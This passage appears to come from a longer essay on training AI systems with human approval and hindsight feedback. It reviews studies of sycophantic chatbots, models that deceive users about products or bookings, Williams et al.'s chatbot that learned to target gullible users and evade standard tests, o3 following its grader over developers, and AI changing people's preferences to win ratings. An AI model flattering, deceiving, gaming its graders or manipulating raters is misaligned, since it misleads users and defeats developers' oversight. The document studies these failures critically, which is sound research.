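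Sugden also doubts that there is always a "true" preference for a nudge to serve. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine a man named Joe who takes cake when the cafeteria displays it at the front, and fruit otherwise. Advocates of nudging might ask what Joe would choose if he had complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe the SuperReasoner and point out that he might still want cake when he sees it first. Good reasoning can correct a mistake about calories, but it doesn't determine how much someone should enjoy cake.

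If they are right, better surveys won't solve the problem. Joe may be satisfied with the cake on Monday and with the fruit on Tuesday, and neither answer has to be a mistake or a rationalization. The person who arranged the food can claim Joe's approval both times.

Sugden prefers to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. This standard doesn't rely on approval, so people can't make a bad arrangement look good by coming to accept it. But it offers little guidance when two arrangements leave people with the same options. The cafeteria has to put something at the front, and Mary can switch plans whether her employer makes Bronze or Gold the default. For cases like hers, Sunstein suggests looking at what well-informed people choose when they have to choose actively, before they get used to either plan.

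## Does waiting for hindsight improve the feedback given to AI systems?

AI developers use people's approval to train their systems as well as to judge them. They usually collect it straight away, so people rate a chatbot's advice before they know whether it was good. Some researchers have proposed hindsight feedback, where people rate the advice after seeing its consequences or a simulation of them. In experiments, this has made chatbots more honest about facts that the consequences reveal. It is less likely to help when people never discover that the advice was bad, or when they come to accept the results.

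### How ratings train a chatbot

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots. In the usual version, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second AI system that scores responses. Then they score the chatbot's new responses with the reward model and adjust the chatbot to produce more responses like those that score well.

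The reward model's scores come from a formula that links them to the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If response A scores 1 point more than response B, raters should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points more, 88% of the time. So when raters pick one kind of response over another in 88% of comparisons, training pushes the scores of the two kinds about 2 points apart, whether raters chose for accuracy or for an encouraging tone.

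Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot that tells her so will disappoint her, while one that falsely says the cheapest set has 8K will please her until the set arrives. If she rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, the false answer will probably get the higher rating, and training will make such answers more common. Her rating depends on how she expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation.

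In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

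In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That might discourage AI systems from making false promises, but long-term satisfaction can also include an acceptance boost.

### Simulated shoppers

In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues compared immediate and hindsight feedback in simulations where customers chose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each customer had one firm requirement and could pick one of three options or none. The chatbot had a list of each option's price and eight features. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them.

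Because the researchers had set the requirement themselves, they could calculate the "true utility" of each decision without asking for anyone's opinion.

| Decision | True utility |
|---|---|
| Choose nothing | 0 |
| Choose an option that doesn't meet the requirement | −1 |
| Choose an option that meets it | Lowest price of any suitable option ÷ price paid |

For example, a customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 gets a score of 0.77.

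The researchers trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes of their decisions. In each setting, it provided 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the conversations without learning how its decision had turned out. With hindsight feedback, it first learned whether the option it had chosen met its requirement.

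The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained it both with a separate reward model and with a method that learns directly from the comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Separate reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct from comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
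| Direct from comparisons | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training with immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Those customers would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback raised the average to 0.18, which is still low, although some customers had no suitable option. The restaurant and course settings gave similar results.

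The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. True utility was 0.12 when the researchers simulated them with the small chatbot's own model, and 0.18 when they used the larger model. Errors in the simulation add noise to the ratings, but they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising false hopes.

### What human shoppers thought

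The researchers also recruited 200 people online to use a version of Llama-3-8B trained with either immediate or hindsight feedback. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could keep the item or return it.

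| | Chatbot trained with immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots almost equally. For the chatbot trained with immediate feedback, the initial rating had no detectable correlation with true utility, so a developer who collected only that rating would have had no warning that the advice was bad.

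This is good evidence that hindsight feedback discourages false claims about products, but the study was an easy test for it. The typical participant finished in about five minutes. Nobody spent their own money or took a television home, and buyers could return anything they didn't like, so they had less reason to rationalize than the students who couldn't exchange their photographs or posters. Someone who had paid for the wrong television and watched it for a year might have decided that 8K hardly matters.

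The researchers also set the requirement, so they could check whether a purchase met it. Someone asking a chatbot whether to leave her husband has no such list of requirements, and her idea of a good marriage may change after she acts on the advice.

### Real consequences two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected hindsight feedback on everyday chatbot use. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate conversations on subjects such as travel, shopping and homework, and again when they opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

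When participants changed their ratings, they usually lowered them. Trust ratings fell in 32 conversations and rose in 8, while accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. In interviews, participants explained that they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere. One had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

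If the main effect of waiting were acceptance, the ratings should have gone up. But two days is a short time, and most of the conversations were about homework, which gives people little to become attached to. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the researchers tested five kinds of rating and found a significant change only in trust (p = .045). If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one result that strong would turn up about one time in five.

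The survey questions may also have lowered the ratings. One participant said the repeated surveys had drawn attention to how readily the chatbot agreed with everything. Gebreegziabher and colleagues had no comparison group that rated a conversation again without having used the advice, so they couldn't separate the effect of the advice's consequences from the effect of being asked twice.

### Harmful conversations that people rated highly

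Some people never find out that the advice they received was bad. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might have left people less able to judge or act for themselves. They used another Claude model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

The researchers looked for three kinds of risk. A conversation could distort someone's beliefs, for example by agreeing that their relatives were spying on them. It could distort their value judgments, as when Claude called a partner "toxic" and the user accepted the verdict. Or it could distort their actions, as when Claude wrote a message to an ex-partner and the user sent it word for word.

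Anthropic estimates that severe risks involving beliefs occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, those involving value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and those involving actions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of positive ratings for conversations of this kind with the average for the whole sample.

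| What might be distorted | Conversations with a moderate or severe risk | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

People who had sent messages written by Claude sometimes came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money, and thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

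The way the researchers identified harm explains part of this pattern, so it is weaker support for hindsight feedback on actions, and weaker evidence against relying on it for beliefs, than it appears. They often recognized a distorted action by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs up. They recognized a distorted belief partly by the user's enthusiasm for it, which makes a thumbs up likely. The classifier could easily have missed users who sent a harmful message and remained pleased with it. The low ratings for distorted actions therefore don't show that most people who act on bad advice come to regret it.

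The study was also observational. The researchers didn't randomly assign some users more cautious answers, so the high ratings could reflect the subjects people discussed or the kind of person who seeks reassurance. They found the same pattern within different subjects, which makes subject a less likely explanation. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users. Because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, they would have missed anyone who regretted the advice a month later and never came back to report it.

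These ratings could still mislead a developer who trained on them. To see whether they already had, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, such as requests for a moral verdict, and generated 32 responses to each. Selecting the responses that the reward model scored highest neither clearly increased nor clearly reduced the share that encouraged deference. The reward model was therefore less biased than the raw thumbs-up data might suggest, but it didn't correct the problem either. The prompts were artificial, and the AI system that judged the responses was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

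### Raters who defend the wrong response

Hindsight feedback also relies on people knowing what they originally preferred. Wu tested this with a version of the choice blindness experiments. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, as raters do in RLHF, and sometimes had to explain their choice on the next page. In four of each person's twenty comparisons, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

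The 50 people missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of theirs. The explanations varied more than you would expect from those figures.

| Explanation after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Praised something in the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Praised something in the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

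One participant was asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, and chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The swapped response wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

People clearly adopted the swapped response in only about a fifth of the explanations. In more than a third, they seem to have remembered what they liked about the original, even though they didn't object to the swap. As in the face experiments, some may have noticed it and kept quiet.

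The swap came after the participant had chosen. In ordinary rating work, the original choice goes straight into the training data, and nobody then shows the rater the wrong response, so the 91% figure does not mean that 91% of the ratings used in RLHF are wrong. The result is more relevant to checking ratings afterwards. If a developer mixed up some of the records and asked raters to confirm them, they would probably miss most of the errors. Hindsight feedback needs an accurate record of what the person asked for and what the chatbot answered, because the person may not notice if the record is wrong.

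### Using AI systems as judges

Developers could avoid some of these problems by having AI systems, rather than people, compare responses. Wu tested fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then told the model it had chosen the other response and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the models accepted this false statement no more than 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Most did well because they could refer to their original answer, which was still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasons, four models became significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still made almost no errors, so not all AI judges have this weakness.

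Most of the models changed their choice when Wu pressured them instead. Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen, said the other was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. Wu gave no reason, but the median switch rate was 91% across thirteen models. (A coding error affected the test of the other two.) Developers who want independent judgments should therefore keep users' opinions out of the judge's instructions. The models Wu tested are older or smaller than the best ones now available, which may be harder to sway.

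### When wrong ratings reach the reward model

Wu also tested how much damage wrong ratings do. Wu randomly reversed some of the comparisons in a public collection of about 160,000 and trained reward models on the result. A good reward model should score the preferred response clearly higher than the rejected one. The gap between the two scores halved when Wu reversed 16% of the comparisons for a small reward model, or 33% for a larger one.

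The usual test of a reward model barely detected the damage. It measures how often the model scores the preferred response higher, so a lead that shrinks from 2 points to 1 still counts as a success. With 30% of the comparisons reversed, the small model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

Wu next had a chatbot write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on the original comparisons then judged the selected responses. When half the comparisons had been reversed, the selected responses were no better than ones picked at random, as expected, because the comparisons no longer carried any information. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen what looked like progress.

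The harm from wrong comparisons depends on which ones are wrong as well as how many. Reversing the 30% of comparisons in which the two responses were closest in score nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to distinguish good responses from bad ones, while reversing the 30% with the clearest differences did much less harm. If raters make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, tests that reverse comparisons at random will understate the harm those mistakes do.

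These results may not carry over to commercial systems. Wu's larger reward model had 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while developers typically use models several times bigger, which may tolerate more errors. Wu also used only one collection of comparisons and didn't train a chatbot on the damaged scores. Most importantly, Wu reversed the comparisons deliberately. The experiment with human raters didn't measure how often real ratings are wrong, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training data has error rates close to those Wu tested.

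### Which errors hindsight corrects

Hindsight feedback works best when the consequences obviously contradict the advice. A shopper who was told her new television had 8K can see that it doesn't, and she will lower her rating even if the chatbot was charming. But someone who believes that relatives are spying on them may take every later event as further proof. Their rating after six months could be as high as one given immediately, so a developer would have to check whether the belief is true.

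*RLHS* proves that longer hindsight makes ratings more accurate. Suppose each month of owning something is worth between 0 and 1 to the owner, and each month counts for 90% as much as the one before. The whole future is then worth at most 10. A rater who compares two purchases using only what has happened by month 10 could misjudge the difference between them by up to 3.1. By month 50, the largest possible error falls to about 0.05.

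The proof assumes that the owner's preferences never change. Suppose instead that the television is worth −1 to her by the standards she had when she bought it, and that she gets used to it at a rate of 0.1 points a month. Her approval will be −0.9 after one month and +0.2 after a year. Waiting gives her more information about the television, but it also gives her more time to accept it. Training on ratings from the first month would discourage the false claim that sold it to her, whereas training on ratings from a year later might reward it. (Other researchers have studied what happens when an AI system can itself change people's preferences.)

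Hindsight can also leave out the options a person turned down. In one of the simulations, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with immediate feedback recommended one for $584, although its information didn't specify whether the racks were adjustable. The chatbot trained with hindsight feedback recommended a suitable one for $950 and described it as the only one that met the requirement, but another suitable dishwasher cost $770. The customer who bought the $950 model got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain, but the true utility was only 0.81.

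The researchers tried to fix this by giving the simulated customer full information about all the options before it rated the service. That is easy in a shop with three dishwashers. If the woman who moved to a new city had moved on a chatbot's advice, she could rate that advice fairly only if she knew how her life would have gone if she had stayed. A simulation could give her a plausible story about that life, but she could not check it.

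## What happens when an AI system can change the people who will judge it?

The proof that longer hindsight makes ratings more accurate assumed that people's preferences never change. Carroll and colleagues dropped that assumption and built a mathematical model in which an AI system's actions can change the standards people use to rate those actions. They compared several goals a developer might give such a system, and the one closest to later approval gave the system the most reason to change the person.

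### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A reward function scores each step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

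A single reward function can't represent a person whose wants change. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, which includes the person's state of mind, θ. This covers anything that affects the person's ratings, including beliefs, tastes and moods. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

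The same person can now rate the same event differently in different states of mind, so the developer has to decide which rating counts. Suppose there are n steps, numbered 0 to n−1, and the person starts in state of mind θ₀ and ends in θₙ. Let R(θ, t) be the rating the person would give, in state of mind θ, to what happens at step t. Three of the paper's eight objectives are as follows.

| Objective | What the system maximizes, on average | Who does the rating |
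|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₁, 1) + … + R(θₙ₋₁, n−1) | The person at each step, as it happens |
| Final reward | R(θₙ, 0) + R(θₙ, 1) + … + R(θₙ, n−1) | The person at the end, looking back on every step |
| Initial reward | R(θ₀, 0) + R(θ₀, 1) + … + R(θ₀, n−1) | The person as they were at the start |

The final-reward objective is the closest to later approval. It is more demanding than the approval criterion, which only requires a minimum level of approval, but a developer who trains a system to get the best possible ratings after the event is in effect using the final-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this objective too, because raters judge a response after reading all of it, when its flattery or confident tone may already have swayed them. The comparison depends on what counts as a step. If a whole response is one step, RLHF looks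 more like maximizing the rating of the next step alone.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories, and can turn him back by leaving him alone. His ratings depend on which state of mind he is in.

| Bob's state of mind | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Before he is drawn in | 10 | −100 |
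| After he is drawn in | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out as his ordinary self and the system maximizes real-time reward. Leaving him alone for n steps earns 10n. Drawing him in earns −100 at the first step, because his ordinary self rates that step, and 100 at every later step, for a total of 100n − 200. This exceeds 10n whenever there are more than two steps.

| Steps | Real-time reward, left alone | Real-time reward, drawn in | Final reward, left alone | Final reward, drawn in |
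|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

(One table in the paper's appendix has the system drawing Bob in from two steps, but these payoffs and the main text both give three.)

Under final reward, the system draws Bob into conspiracy theories even if there is only one step, because he gives his rating after they have changed him and his original −100 never counts. The approval criterion wouldn't prevent this, since Bob approves of what happened whether or not the system influences him. A system that only had to meet the criterion could leave him alone, but maximizing his final rating requires drawing him in.

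Carroll and colleagues argue that Bob's ratings can show he is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if his ratings in the two states of mind are on the same scale, which a defender of real-time reward would have to assume. Von Weizsäcker had the same doubt about comparing a villager's 7 with a city dweller's 6. Ordinary Bob couldn't settle the matter by lowering his −100 to −1,000, because the conspiracy theorist Bob could raise his rating in response.

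The appendix contains a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would not object to nudging Diana. But a formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so somebody has to decide which changes in a person are acceptable.

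A system may have a reason to act against a person's preference even when the person holds that preference in every state of mind. In another of the paper's examples, a person in an ordinary state of mind rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, the person rates them at 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone in both states, but influence adds 20 points to every rating, much like a large acceptance boost.

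Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns a total real-time reward of 15. Influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25, or 45. Under final reward, the best policy is to leave them alone for two steps and influence them at the third, which earns 25 + 25 + 20, or 70. The system would therefore behave as the person wishes at first, then influence them just before they answer the survey.

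### Locking in the first preference

Under the initial-reward objective, the system gains nothing from Bob's later opinions, so it leaves him alone if he starts out as his ordinary self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, it would draw him back in against his wishes. Asking him again every few months might not help, since by then he would want things to stay as they are.

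Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a less dramatic case, in which a developer trains a therapy chatbot on what a user named Charlie wants at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging these even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

An AI system that follows a person's initial preferences can still change that person. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he has never pursued it and wouldn't enjoy the life. A system that maximizes initial reward would urge him to become one. He would then hate being a poet and lose the ambition, but the system would keep encouraging him because he had wanted it at the start.

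Today's AI systems can also hold on to a user's old preferences simply because they fail to infer that those preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of generated conversations with users whose preferences changed. The users never stated their new preferences, so the models had to infer them from events in the users' lives. All of the models picked the user's outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. Failing to infer a change is different from trying to prevent it, but a user could end up with the same outdated advice.

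### Long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about real-time reward. Suppose a person has two possible states of mind, the system can move them permanently from the first to the second, and chance plays no part. If the system can earn a higher long-run average rating per step by making this change than by never making it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

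This is because the system loses a limited number of points by changing someone, but keeps gaining points afterward. If it loses 1,000 points during the change and then gains 1 point per step, it makes up the loss after 1,000 steps. Raising the loss to a million points would only delay this. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can change back, and it doesn't imply that the change is bad. It would apply equally to a tutor that makes a child put up with dull exercises and then enjoy mathematics for life.

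A short horizon rules out influence that takes a long time to work or to benefit the system, but not influence that works immediately. For example, a recommendation system that optimizes only one step ahead may recommend clickbait because people click on it. Clickbait also makes people trust later recommendations less, but only a system with a longer horizon would account for that. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also lead a system to learn to make people addicted.

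According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), existing reinforcement learning methods for language models account only for people's immediate preferences. The paper recommends collecting data on how preferences change over longer periods and using it to discourage harmful changes. Developers would have to do both, because a system trained only to maximize longer-term ratings would have more time to raise them by changing the people who give them.

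### Persuading people and choosing what they will accept

An AI system can get high final ratings by influencing the people who give them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how a chatbot could learn to do this. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. The model learned to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted encouragement, and to say that a failed booking had gone through.

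In one version, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character, and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing unusual. When the researchers let trained models reason in private, the reasoning mostly justified whatever training had rewarded, much as people rationalize. But the simulated users were other language models, some of them designed to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would reward such advice.

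A system can also get high ratings without persuading anyone, by choosing outcomes that people come to accept. Suppose the firm that transfers its employees asks an AI system whether to offer six-month trials or permanent moves. The options might compare as follows, using made-up numbers.

| | Value to the employee | Acceptance boost | Approval a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 2 | 1 | 3 |
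| Permanent transfer | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A system trained on approval a year later would learn to recommend permanent transfers, even though trials benefit the employees more. It wouldn't need to understand why permanent transfers get better ratings. An auditor who read all its messages would find no flattery or false claims. A shorter horizon wouldn't help, because the system makes only one recommendation and the employees then rationalize the choice themselves.

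No experiment has yet shown an AI system learning to do this, but the conditions it would need are ordinary. The system must be able to choose between outcomes and learn from later ratings, and people must accept some outcomes more readily than others, as students seemed to do in the small photograph and poster experiments.

Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly enough to cover both routes. In their model, a system influences someone if the person's state of mind develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a similar baseline to limit how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences. The definition used by Carroll and colleagues includes accidental changes, which some earlier researchers had considered less worrying than changes a system benefits from making. It makes little difference to the transferred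 employees whether the system models their growing acceptance or only benefits from it.

### Do AI systems learn to follow their graders?

A system that deliberately changes its judge must first be sensitive to what the judge rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training increases this sensitivity in models. It is hard to observe directly because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developer, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

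The researchers therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

They repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

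| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The copies differed only in the documents, so this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the late model's behavior, not just its reasoning. The late model was also very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions could have mistaken it for a reliably honest model.

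The researchers found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training progressed, versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. Their behavior changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties and no grader was involved. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and models with safety training may behave differently.

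Højmark and colleagues studied automated graders whose preferences the model had no opportunity to change. Following a grader is only part of what the first route requires, and none of their tests measured whether a model would try to alter its grader's standards. The second route doesn't require a model to follow a grader at all, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can take actions that reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward.

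### How much can a chatbot change people's views?

Whether an AI system gains from persuasion also depends on how easily people's views change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot in everyday life. After four weeks of normal use, some people's chatbots began to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others kept the normal chatbot, and at the end of another eight weeks some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

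| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in the direction argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Basic income seldom came up with the covert chatbot. Four in ten people never had a conversation that mentioned it, even after the researchers added features that steered everyone towards economic topics. The views of those who did hear the chatbot's arguments moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, which is still small. The covert chatbot typically wrote only 54 words about basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. The comparison also favours open persuasion somewhat, because the researchers measured its effect immediately.

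This is more reassuring about a company that wants to spread its political opinions unnoticed than about a chatbot whose advice people will later rate. If a woman asks whether to leave her husband, the chatbot can influence how she sees the decision without waiting for a chance to bring it up. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. One instructed to present social media favorably moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations more than a balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

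The covert persuasion also made people slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Training on user approval would therefore tend to discourage persuasion that people notice and dislike, but not influence they welcome. The researchers instructed their chatbot to persuade but didn't train it to persuade better or to raise its own ratings, so a system trained for either purpose might have larger effects.

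A much smaller study found that changes in moral judgment can last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later.

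Some of this could have happened without the chatbot, since people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time. Ratings in the control condition stayed the same overall, but they included both high and low scores, so movements towards the middle could have canceled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, but their evidence is indirect, since it is that people found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

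### Changes that nobody intended

Talking with a chatbot can shift people's priorities even when it doesn't argue for a position. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked for up to ten minutes with a chatbot that acted as a thinking partner and did not name any values or argue for anything. Their stated priorities moved towards personal concerns by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the rating scale, compared with those of people who saw AI output without interacting with it. The shift was short-lived, so someone who rates a chatbot's advice right after the conversation may be judging it by slightly different priorities from the ones they will have later.

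People also come to prefer a kind of help they have just received. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned most people a partner for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among people who had asked for a human.

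Much of this may be learning. People who talked to the AI found it about a point more supportive than they had expected, while people who had asked for a human and got one were disappointed. Both groups had learned something about their partner, which is what later approval is supposed to reflect. But each person had tried only one kind of partner, so neither group could fairly compare the two.

People rated the AI higher than human partners mainly when they had asked for the AI. But according to a language model's coding of the conversations, the AI was equally empathetic towards those who had asked for it and those who had asked for a human. That looks like choice-supportive rationalization, but because people chose which partner to ask for, those who asked for the AI may already have been more inclined to like it.

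The researchers also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned each person to discuss personal subjects, non-personal subjects or anything they liked. Before and after the study, they asked whether people would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues.

| Assigned subject | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
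| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Over the same month, the share of all participants who said they would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Nobody had told ChatGPT to promote itself. The final sample was much smaller than the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out. The researchers also didn't track whom people actually turned to for support.

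If OpenAI had asked these people at the end of the month whether it was good that they could discuss personal problems with an AI, those who had personal conversations would probably have approved more than they did at the start. Some would have learned that it helped them. Others might have grown used to it, or begun to confide less in their friends and so had less to compare it with. Training a system to increase that approval would reward it for making conversations more personal, whichever explanation was true.

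## Which changes make an approval criterion harder to satisfy by acceptance alone?

Ruth, an accountant, tells an AI assistant that she is bored at work. Over several weeks, the assistant steers her towards teaching. She resigns, retrains and finds a job at a school, and two years later she says it was the right decision. The assistant hasn't failed her by the approval criterion, but she might have said the same about any career it had suggested, or about staying in accounting.

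Her approval is especially likely to include an acceptance boost because she was probably unsure about her career when she asked for advice. *Constructive Alignment* cites evidence that choosing something changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand.

Five practical changes would make it harder for the assistant to pass the test merely because Ruth got used to teaching. Researchers have also proposed giving the assistant a different goal, so that it gains less by changing her.

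### Writing down standards in advance

Before giving any advice, the assistant could ask Ruth what would make a new career a success. Suppose she writes that she wants to earn at least $60,000, have her evenings free and find the work interesting. Two years later she earns $48,000, marks homework most evenings and loves teaching. She rates the move 9 out of 10, though it meets only one of her three standards.

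With the list in front of her, Ruth can't tell herself that she never cared about money. But the list doesn't prove her rating wrong, because she may have discovered that interesting work matters more to her than she thought. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses training AI systems on moral judgments that change over time. It distinguishes legitimate changes, which a system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. To tell them apart, developers have to know why someone's judgment changed. For example, they might give more weight to a judgment if the person had thought about all the information presented.

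A mismatch between the list and the rating is a reason to ask Ruth more questions. If the list always took precedence over the rating, nothing she learned could count. The women in Andhra Pradesh, for example, would probably not have listed clean water before the government program reached them.

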